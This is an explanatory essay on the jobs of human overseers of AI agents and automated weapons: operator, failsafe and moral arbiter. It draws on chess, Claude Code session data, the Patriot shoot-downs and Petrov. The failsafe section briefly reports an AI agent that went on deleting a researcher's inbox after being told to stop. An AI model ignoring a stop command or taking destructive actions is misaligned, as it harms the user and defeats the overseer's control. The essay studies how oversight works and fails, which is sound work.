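# The Three Jobs of Human Overseers of AI Agents: Operator, Failsafe and Moral Arbiter

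## Three jobs inside "human oversight"

Human oversight means assigning people to direct, watch, correct or authorise what an automated system does. Laws, company policies and military rules mostly call for it as if it were one task, but it includes at least three. The operator supplies something the system needs but lacks, the failsafe notices when the system is failing and stops it, and the moral arbiter judges whether an act should happen at all. The defence analyst Paul Scharre drew this distinction for weapons that select and attack targets in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). It applies equally to software that acts on its own in an office, where the stakes are usually lower and the overseer often has other work to do.

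### AI agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, without a person directing each one. For example, a model is an agent if it has access to someone's mailbox and calendar, chooses which messages to answer and sends the replies itself, but not if it only drafts a reply for the person to copy and send.

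*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but ordinary case called the Secretary Agent. The head of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an agent. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting incoming messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, turning down low-priority requests and passing on whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include collaborators, students, journalists and administrators, and she owes them different degrees of confidentiality. Most of the messages hardly matter, but a few that matter a good deal arrive in the same stream.

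An overseer is any person assigned to direct, watch, correct or authorise what such a system does. Here the overseer is the research lead herself, which is typical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents blur the line between user and overseer, because someone who only wanted help with a task must also grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee where they might lead. A hospital or an air force can appoint different people to do these things, but someone using an agent to manage their own inbox usually has to do them all.

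Standard descriptions of oversight combine the jobs in much the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks drawn from earlier research, including recognising failures, spotting malicious manipulation and making normative judgements about justice and fairness. Someone who is good at recognising failures may not be good at judging what is fair. The European Union's AI Act also combines the jobs. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the system's output, halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and decide in any particular situation to disregard its output. The article does not divide these powers among people. It requires at least two people for remote biometric identification, but they all verify the same match. These rules will apply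 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Approval gates and standing vetoes

An overseer's power over an agent takes two basic forms, an approval gate and a standing veto. With an approval gate, the system cannot act until a person says yes. With a standing veto, the system acts by default, but a person may stop or change what it does. The research lead has a gate if every reply sits in a drafts folder until she presses "send", and a veto if each reply goes out after ten minutes unless she cancels it. The difference is easiest to see when she is away, because replies then wait under a gate but go out unreviewed under a veto.

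Writing about automation has two common phrases for these arrangements. In Scharre's usage, a human is "in the loop" when the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval before continuing, and "on the loop" when the machine carries on unless the human intervenes. (He adds "out of the loop" for a machine that nobody can supervise or correct while it works, such as a thermostat in an empty house.) Other writers are less strict, and some say "in the loop" of a manager with a veto, who could in theory override a hiring recommendation but need not do anything for it to take effect.

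A well-known scale of automation places human approval and human veto at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the two roles by their place in the chain of causes and argue that this small step changes the kind of role the human plays. They call the approval requirement a gate and the veto a switch.

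Neither arrangement is much use unless the overseer has real power. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, says a person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or modify a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the review calls this "notification rather than control".

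Human overseers also have weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's outputs or actions without enough independent checking. It particularly threatens approval gates, because a person who approves everything has technically done what the arrangement requires. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. It most affects the standing veto, whose holder may watch hours of correct behaviour before needing to act. It can occur without automation bias, since an overseer who deeply distrusts a system can still miss its one bad action late in a long shift.

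Both problems get worse as the volume of replies rises. At forty replies an hour, an approval gate would require a decision from the research lead every ninety seconds. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each reply substantively would leave her making the decisions one by one again, which she had hoped to avoid, while periodically checking overall patterns would be too coarse to protect the commitments she cares about. They would have her set limits and values before the agent runs and revise them after inspecting what it did.

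### Scharre's three roles

Scharre classifies human oversight by what the person is there to contribute, rather than by when they can act, as gates and vetoes do. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, he examined weapons that still had a human in the loop and identified three roles that the human filled.

- The human as *essential operator*: the weapon "cannot accurately and effectively complete engagements" without this person.
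- The human as *moral agent*: this person makes value-based judgements about whether force is appropriate, for example whether the military need to destroy a target outweighs the harm to whatever stands near it.
- The human as *fail-safe*: this person can intervene and alter or halt the weapon's operation if it begins to fail, or if circumstances change so that the attack is no longer appropriate.

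"Moral arbiter" names the same role as "moral agent" and avoids confusion with "AI agent". Other lists of roles are possible. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who also write about weapons, count answering for the outcome among the human roles.

Scharre uses the word "appropriate" in his definitions of both the moral agent and the fail-safe, but his account of failure helps to distinguish them. He writes that a system has failed when it no longer behaves as its human operator intended. The failsafe therefore checks whether the system is doing what someone intended, while the moral arbiter judges the intention itself, even when the system is carrying it out perfectly.

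Scharre illustrates the roles with an episode from the air campaign over Kosovo, taken from *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015). On 17 April 1999, two F-15E fighters set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, which an officer in the aircraft steers remotely using the picture from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. The crew had launched on coordinates from the air operations centre and could not yet see the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened. The crew took the shape on the screen for a tower, then recognised a church and scanned the area around it. With three seconds left, the weapons officer called out "I'm ditching in this field" and steered the weapon into empty ground several hundred metres away. Aircrew who later reviewed the tape, including Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel,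 found nothing they could positively identify as a radar, but the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

In Scharre's reading, the crew did all three jobs in those nine seconds. They were operators because the weapon would not have been accurate without someone flying it. They acted as failsafes when they watched it in flight and aborted because the scene differed from what they had expected. And they acted as moral arbiters when they judged that the target did not justify the likely damage to a church.

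The actual event does not clearly separate the failsafe from the moral arbiter. The radar was not where the coordinates put it, so the crew had reason to abort even without a moral concern about hitting the church. Pietrucha thinks that if the crew had found the radar close to the church, they would probably have ditched the weapon anyway, because the consequences of hitting the church outweighed the value of hitting the radar. In that case the coordinates would have been right, the weapon working and the target in view, so only a moral judgement would have stopped the strike.

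The cockpit also held two people. The weapons officer had the controls and made the final call, but the crew recognised the church by talking to each other, which weakens the episode as evidence that one person can do all three jobs under pressure. Pietrucha tells the story as an advocate of keeping aircrew in fighters, but he describes two similar cases that suggest the episode was not a fluke. Two weeks later, he led a flight of four aircraft that found a church in the crosshairs and again ditched its weapons. Another four aircraft, whose crews had been forewarned, found a private vehicle and a busload of nuns at their target and brought their weapons home.

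Scharre then considers a GPS-guided bomb, which finds its own way to a set of coordinates. Once the crew releases it, they no longer have the operator's job. They can still act as failsafe and moral arbiter, but only if they can see the target area immediately before impact and have a link through which they can abort the bomb in flight. The officer who flew the AGM-130 had both the view and the means of turning away because steering required them. When a bomb steers itself, designers have to add them deliberately. The crew also needs enough time to use them, and Scharre warns that the pressures that led a military to automate the steering may make the remaining jobs harder.

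Civilian systems split the work in other ways. Life-support machines keep a patient alive, while people make the moral judgement about whether to continue. On a commercial airliner, automation does most of the flying and the pilots serve largely as failsafes.

The arrangement a person works under does not determine which job that person does. The US military's C-RAM system shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at its bases. It tracks incoming fire and marks off protected sectors around friendly aircraft. In theory it could complete an engagement lawfully and safely on its own, but a person must confirm each target. This is an approval gate, but the person works mainly as a failsafe, checking that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The airline pilot is also a failsafe, but works under a different arrangement, a standing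 veto.

### The three jobs at an inbox

All three jobs can arise over a single email. Suppose a journalist asks the research lead about the results of an unpublished study, and the agent drafts a reply. The agent does not know that the co-authors agreed by telephone yesterday to discuss the study in public. The research lead acts as the operator when she supplies this fact, because the agent cannot answer correctly without it. She acts as the failsafe when she notices that the agent has attached the participants' raw data instead of the summary, and stops the message. Now suppose the attachment is correct and the reply is accurate, but early publicity would harm a doctoral student whose thesis rests on the results. The agent has done what she asked, but she acts as the moral arbiter when she considers what she owes the student and decides whether the reply should go out.

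A failsafe has to be able to stop a failure as well as notice it. CNAS (2026) recounts that a safety researcher at Meta saw her AI agent rapidly deleting her inbox and told it to stop, but it ignored her and apologised afterwards.

In the division of jobs, the operator is always a person, the one whose contribution the system needs to do its task well. The word "operator" has other common meanings. Scharre himself often writes "human operator" for whoever is in charge of a machine, including someone who serves only as a failsafe. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed, defines the operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". AI companies use the word for a business that deploys a model in its own product. If the research lead had bought her agent from a software firm that built it on another company's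 model, the model's developer might call that firm the operator.

Scharre expected technical progress to remove people from the operator role in many circumstances, but thought that automating the moral arbiter or the failsafe might be far harder. For now, the research lead does all three jobs at once, alone and with other work to do. Can one person do all three well, or does doing one make them worse at another? And as agents become faster and harder to understand, which jobs can a person still do?

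## The operator's job

The operator is the person whose contribution a system needs to do its task well. Scharre's performance test identifies operators by asking whether the system could do the task accurately and effectively without them. Baum and Laux use a causal test, which asks whether the process would produce any output at all without the person. The two tests can give different answers because the causal test identifies anyone the process has to wait for, including people who contribute nothing.

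### Needed for a good result, or for any result

Baum and Laux call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A mandatory signature is constitutive even if it has become routine. They call a role corrective if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override one, or alter the process itself. One person can have both roles in the same system. In their example, an automated car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses the route by default, though the driver can override it. The driver's role is therefore constitutive for lane changes and corrective for routes.

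Suppose the research lead must click "approve" before her agent sends each reply, and she clicks without reading. She passes the causal test, but the replies would be just as good without her, so she fails the performance test and is not an operator. The C-RAM crews, who serve as failsafes, are also causally necessary without being operators. Scharre quotes a crew member who explains that they do not aim the weapon or directly control its fire, but only press the button that authorises it to fire.

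The tests can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the agent sends each reply after ten minutes unless the research lead cancels it. A journalist asks about the study, which the lead's co-authors have agreed by telephone to discuss. The journalist will get an answer even if the lead does nothing, but it will be right only if the lead tells the agent about the call. The lead is therefore an operator, even though the process does not wait for her.

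Changing a setting can immediately turn a constitutive role into a corrective one, but it doesn't make the system more capable. The need for an operator goes away only if someone improves the system, simplifies the task or accepts worse results. The performance test is also a matter of degree, because "accurately and effectively" doesn't specify how good the results must be. For example, a research lead who accepts a few clumsy replies has less to contribute than one who doesn't.

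The performance test compares the performance of a person and machine working together against that of the machine alone. A comparison with the unaided person shows only whether the machine helps the person. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls an improvement over the unaided person "augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for teams that do better than either member alone. It reports a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance on average, but the teams did no better on average than their better member. Someone who performs much better with an AI system may therefore add nothing to what the system can do alone.

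### What became of the human in computer chess

Chess players have long worked with machines that could already beat them. World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he founded a form of chess in which a human and a chess program play as a team. Such a team is called a centaur, and in 2016 Scharre used it as his model for combining people with machines. The programs analysed possible moves and caught blunders. The human managed strategy, pointed the programs towards promising lines, dealt with conflicts between their results and chose the move.

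Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use any computer help they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs, or teams of humans and computers, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in these events. The computer chess expert Kenneth Regan found a less clear result in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which compared 850 performances from the tournaments with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the computers.

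In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four things the human added. A human could sometimes judge better than the program which lines to search, notice where programs disagreed and have them search further there, manage the clock, and set traps based on the opponent's prepared openings. Most of these advantages became harder to exploit as programs improved. Spotting disagreements held up best, but the human had to look deeper and deeper to find a serious one, and it was harder to know which program to trust once they were all close to perfect.

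The human's value also depended on the time available. In about 2008, the best teams were still stronger than programs alone at ninety minutes a game, but by 2013 some of the players Cowen was following thought this was no longer true. They thought humans still helped in correspondence chess, where a player may have a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, humans had added nothing for some time. Scharre drew on this post and expected that humans would eventually add nothing, however much time they had.

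Correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines, was thus the human's best remaining chance. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game he found a strong rook move that a published guide to the opening did not mention. The engines of the time preferred castling, which left White a pawn up in an endgame that was a certain draw. Programs based on neural networks then made such finds much rarer. Edwards won the world final with only two wins, one of them the result of a clerical error. In another game from that final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. He then gave up the plan because the next step would have exceeded the limit on moves without a capture or pawn move, and the game was drawn.

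The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one competitor, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly. Ten players shared the title. Any remaining differences in skill between the players had stopped affecting the results. This does not prove that the players added nothing, since no engine entered alone for comparison.

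There is some evidence that people and machines can still complement each other. Shoresh combined a program trained to imitate human play with a much stronger engine and found high potential for synergy. But a neural network learned to recognise which partner had the advantage better than a chess expert could. So human-like moves may still be useful to an engine even if no person is needed to choose between the partners. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that the place where people add value can "migrate" as machines improve, rather than disappear.

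Chess leaves little room for the operator's job to shift in that way, because the aim is fixed and both players can see the whole board. The research lead's agent has neither a fixed aim nor a full view of the situation. It may write better letters than she does and still lack information about what her co-authors said on the phone, or whether she would rather please the journalist or protect a student.

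### What people still supply to AI agents

This division of work is easiest to observe in software development. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An automated classifier estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent took around ten actions per instruction on average.

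People also give the agent information, decisions and access while it works. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), which summarizes an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people interrupted the agent most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). Only 11% of these stops were requests for approval.

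Supplying credentials is an odd case, because an agent without a password may be able to do the task and lack only access. A person who types in the password unblocks the agent, but an administrator could quickly make that step unnecessary by granting access. Supplying a goal is different, since a more capable agent may be better at guessing what someone wants but still has to learn it from somewhere.

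How well the operator knows the task seems to matter. Anthropic rated users' expertise in the task at hand and counted a session as a "verified success" if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the user had achieved their aim. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. People in software occupations had verified successes in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

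These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the work, but Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. The study also left out sessions without a person in the conversation, so it cannot show how much worse the agent would have done alone. It does suggest that people are still operators in this work and matter a good deal when something goes wrong.

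### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

If the system handles everything except the hard cases, the operator's remaining work is harder than the old job was. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analyzed the consequences for industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In her account, a designer who considers people unreliable tries to eliminate the operator by automating whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has planned how to support. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

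Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

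The problem is worse at the moment of takeover, because something has probably gone wrong and the operator has to take unusual actions with more skill than average. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to act at once cannot. Bainbridge writes that automation can make the difficult parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts.

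The first generation of monitors may hide these problems because they used to run the process manually and are "riding on their skills", as Bainbridge puts it. Their successors will never have had those skills. Operators at one plant seem to have felt the loss of their skills. Managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

There is a further irony in asking a person to check a computer's decisions when the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The person cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear how reliable that judgement is.

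Bainbridge would leave some of the work to machines, with alarms to catch rare events and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. To maintain their skills, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. But nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

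Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies, and her prediction about later generations was untested when she made it. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies persisted.

### Does using agents erode the operator's skills?

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt an answer, so over time they get worse at the thinking they need to judge the agent's work. People who are new to a task may never learn it well enough to judge the work. Experts are vulnerable too, especially just outside their specialism, as when an experienced developer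 uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

The cited studies vary in how directly they address whether people who rely on AI lose the skill to oversee it. The closest is a study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which raised concern about lost skill after exposure to AI. Another study recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found reduced connectivity in those who used a language model, but this is far from showing that they had become worse at catching a model's mistakes. Research on experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but busy people can take them without having lost any skill.

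Machines do not always make people less skilled. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the gradual spread of chess computers to study their effect on players and found that players improved because the computers substituted for scarce human training partners, although the players missed out on learning to exploit typically human mistakes. A player training against a computer still chooses every move, and so gets the practice that someone loses by handing a task to an agent. This fits Bainbridge's explanation that skills decline through disuse.

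Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often partway through a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, and the difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

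Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help overseers but would not solve the problem. They point out that a person needs critical skills to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or encourage misplaced trust. Better tools also do nothing about sessions that go on too long or overseers who lack the expertise for the task. This seems broadly right, since a fuller account of a plan will not much help an overseer who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one.

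Mitchell and colleagues reject the remaining objection, that well-aligned systems will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that current rules require oversight anyway. They also see a danger in relying on training from human preferences. If tired or deskilled people approve whatever reads fluently, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training could favour agents that write easily skimmed plans over agents that write sound ones. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

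Their proposals for preserving skill resemble Bainbridge's. People would regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. These practices use up some of the time the agent saves. The Anthropic figures suggest that they need not take much time, because most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only modestly better than intermediates. It might be enough for the research lead to answer some of her own letters every week.

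## The failsafe's job

The failsafe watches for failures and changed circumstances, but cannot always step in before something goes wrong. Scharre points out that people may learn of a failure only after it has happened, even if they approve each action. They can still limit the damage, so someone may do the failsafe's job well even when an accident occurs.

Unlike an operator, who improves the system's ordinary results, a failsafe adds nothing on most days, because the system would have done just as well with nobody watching. The job is therefore hard to practise, and overseers can easily neglect it.

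### From watching to a safe state

Suppose the research lead's agent starts attaching participants' raw data to its replies. To act as the failsafe, she has to do five things:

1. Observe what the agent is sending, by opening the attachments or reading a log that lists them.
2. Recognise that the file is the wrong one.
3. Decide whether to hold back one message or halt the agent altogether.
4. Stop it, with a command that it obeys or by cutting off its access to the mailbox.
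5. Bring matters to a safe state, by finding out who has the data, asking them to delete it and making sure the agent won't attach it again.

A failsafe can notice a problem and decide to act but still fail. The Meta researcher saw her agent deleting her inbox and told it to stop, but it did not obey. Over Kosovo, the weapons officer could not halt a missile in flight, so to call off the attack, the officer had to find an empty field to steer it into.

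Gaube and colleagues describe a similar process of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Otherwise the overseer may miss a failure. The overseer can also stop a system that is working. If the research lead halted her agent at every odd phrase, she would catch most of its failures but get little help from it.

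### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve.
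- *Self-control*: the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a working group at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, identified the same four factors. The group included several of the people who had proposed those factors, so this is not independent confirmation.

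An overseer without causal power can only watch the harm happen. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's actions. They call these "pseudo-options", as distinct from real but unattractive options such as halting a whole production line. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. People in this position may sense their lack of control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

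An overseer may lack epistemic access even when the system holds the right information. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Ding (2024) notes that the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper, during combat. An engineer at the contractor had pushed in the 1970s for the display to show the rate of change, but his managers objected that space was limited and that more information might overload the crew.

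Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. This overseer has a working stop button and good information, but can't keep paying attention to either. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect. A split-second reaction can still count as self-controlled, for instance when someone slams the stop button because a factory robot is about to injure a worker.

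Overseers with bad intentions can use their position to cause harm, as when a racist overseeing university admissions overrides the system's high rankings of applicants of colour. Conflicts of interest and badly chosen incentives are more ordinary problems. If overseers must file a report every time they override a system, they may let a doubtful output pass because they can't easily explain what is wrong with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight work more satisfying could improve people's intentions, although designers may be able to do little about ill will.

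All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough in a given setting. They also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for failing to prevent a harm, regardless of their job description.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

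The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each shot, while in automatic mode they can only veto shots. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed to correct the mistake. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the operator accepted the classification and approved it. An Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

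Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to improve the crews' vigilance, describes in *Patriot Wars* how the second shoot-down happened under this precaution. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18.

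Scharre writes that humans were in the loop for both engagements, but this is true of the second only in a limited sense. The standby setting worked as an approval gate, so the tactical director could have prevented the launch by leaving the batteries on standby. He took them off standby because he either did not know or did not remember that they would then fire.

An Army board judged that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but they show that it depends on how much he could have known while the missile was in the air.

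People eventually stopped the shoot-downs. Scharre argues that there could have been many more if they hadn't, because the faults behind the loss of the Tornado were likely to recur. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. Within two days of the Tornado's loss, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. The coalition had 60 batteries in the field and flew 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare fault had many chances to occur.

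After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the campaign. The Air Force, rather than the crews at the consoles, had stopped the Patriot, and only after an earlier precaution had failed.

Stopping the Patriot also put the people it was protecting at risk. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission to fire, so the decision took Patriot "out of the fight", as Hawley puts it. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

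It is less clear whether better crews would have prevented the deaths. Hawley criticises the crews' training for being too short and relying on rote drills, and says that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". Ding puts more weight on how the military bought and developed the software. The system had already had trouble identifying friendly aircraft in exercises, and its design left crews little time or information to overrule it. He thinks more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of an AI weapon are largely fixed by the time it is in the field.

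These explanations are compatible, and Hawley also criticises the development process. The design limited what even a good crew could do, and poor training made crews less likely to reach that limit.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was required to report the attack to headquarters. But he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and the new system was probably wrong, so he reported a malfunction instead. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

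Petrov's decision is a clearer example of the failsafe's job than the aborted strike near the Serbian church, because he had to judge whether the warning was true, not whether retaliation would be right. He could not see any missiles, but his idea of what a real first strike would look like gave him a reason to doubt the warning that did not depend on the warning system. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado could not see the target either, and had about a minute to decide, with a misclassified aircraft and a faulty identification system.

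Scharre says that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Programmers could have included a rule to distrust warnings of very small attacks, but only if they had thought of it beforehand, whereas a person can draw on knowledge that nobody expected to be relevant.

But the case is weaker evidence for human failsafes than it may seem. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm, and as Scharre acknowledges, we can only guess what they would have done. Petrov could not check his inference in time. The same reasoning could have been disastrous in a real attack, and he is famous partly because he was right. He also had to depart from his instructions, so an organisation that trains its officers to pass on every alarm may not have a failsafe even with someone at the console.

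### C-RAM and the difference between position and job

The designers of C-RAM, the gun system whose crews must confirm each target, built it after the Patriot shoot-downs, and Scharre thinks this is why it has two overlapping safeguards. The software tracks friendly aircraft more precisely than people could, while the crew can react to circumstances the software does not cover. Requiring confirmation also separates each engagement from the next, so one error does not automatically lead to more. Scharre compares the person to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too quickly.

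The gun cannot fire without the crew's approval, but the crew's job is to catch the gun's mistakes. At least 30 countries have similar defensive systems with modes that fire without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. The person has the same job in these modes and makes the same checks, but can veto firing instead of having to approve it.

A person's position in the process does not determine their job. Suppose debris from intercepted rockets could fall on a nearby village, and commanders tell the C-RAM crew member to weigh that risk before confirming a target. The crew member would press the same button at the same point in the process, but would now be a moral arbiter as well as a failsafe.

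The person's causal position still matters because it determines what happens if they do nothing. If a C-RAM crew member freezes, the gun doesn't fire and a mortar round may hit the base, whereas a gun in automatic mode fires unless its supervisor stops it, possibly at a friendly aircraft. An approval gate is therefore better when a wrong action would be worse than a delay, and a standing veto is better when a delay would be worse. Militaries use automatic modes because a large salvo of rockets or missiles could overwhelm anyone trying to approve each shot.

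### When the system loses its overseer

A failsafe also needs a working connection to the system. Scharre notes that the people who supervise automatic defensive weapons are usually on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon. They have wired connections and can physically disable it if the controls fail. A remote overseer depends on software and communications, which an enemy may hack or jam.

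Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a system will do if it loses contact. Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed military vehicle.

- *Fail-safe*: the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already authorised, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- *Fail-dangerous*: the vehicle is under the same limits when attacking, but may use limited, proportional lethal force to defend itself.
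- *Fail-deadly*: the vehicle may also attack new targets that nobody has specifically approved.

"Fail-safe" here describes a machine's setting, while the failsafe is a person. The fail-safe setting limits the vehicle to what a person approved, but it can still be dangerous. Nobody can withdraw that approval, so the vehicle may still attack an authorised target after civilians have moved next to it.

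Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly setting may sometimes carry less overall risk for a military's own forces. But he doubts that militaries need fully autonomous weapons for attacks in contested areas. Jamming does not always cut off all communication, and a person in a nearby vehicle could often still approve targets over a short-range link. He is more open to a fail-dangerous setting, since a vehicle that cannot defend itself may be easy to destroy.

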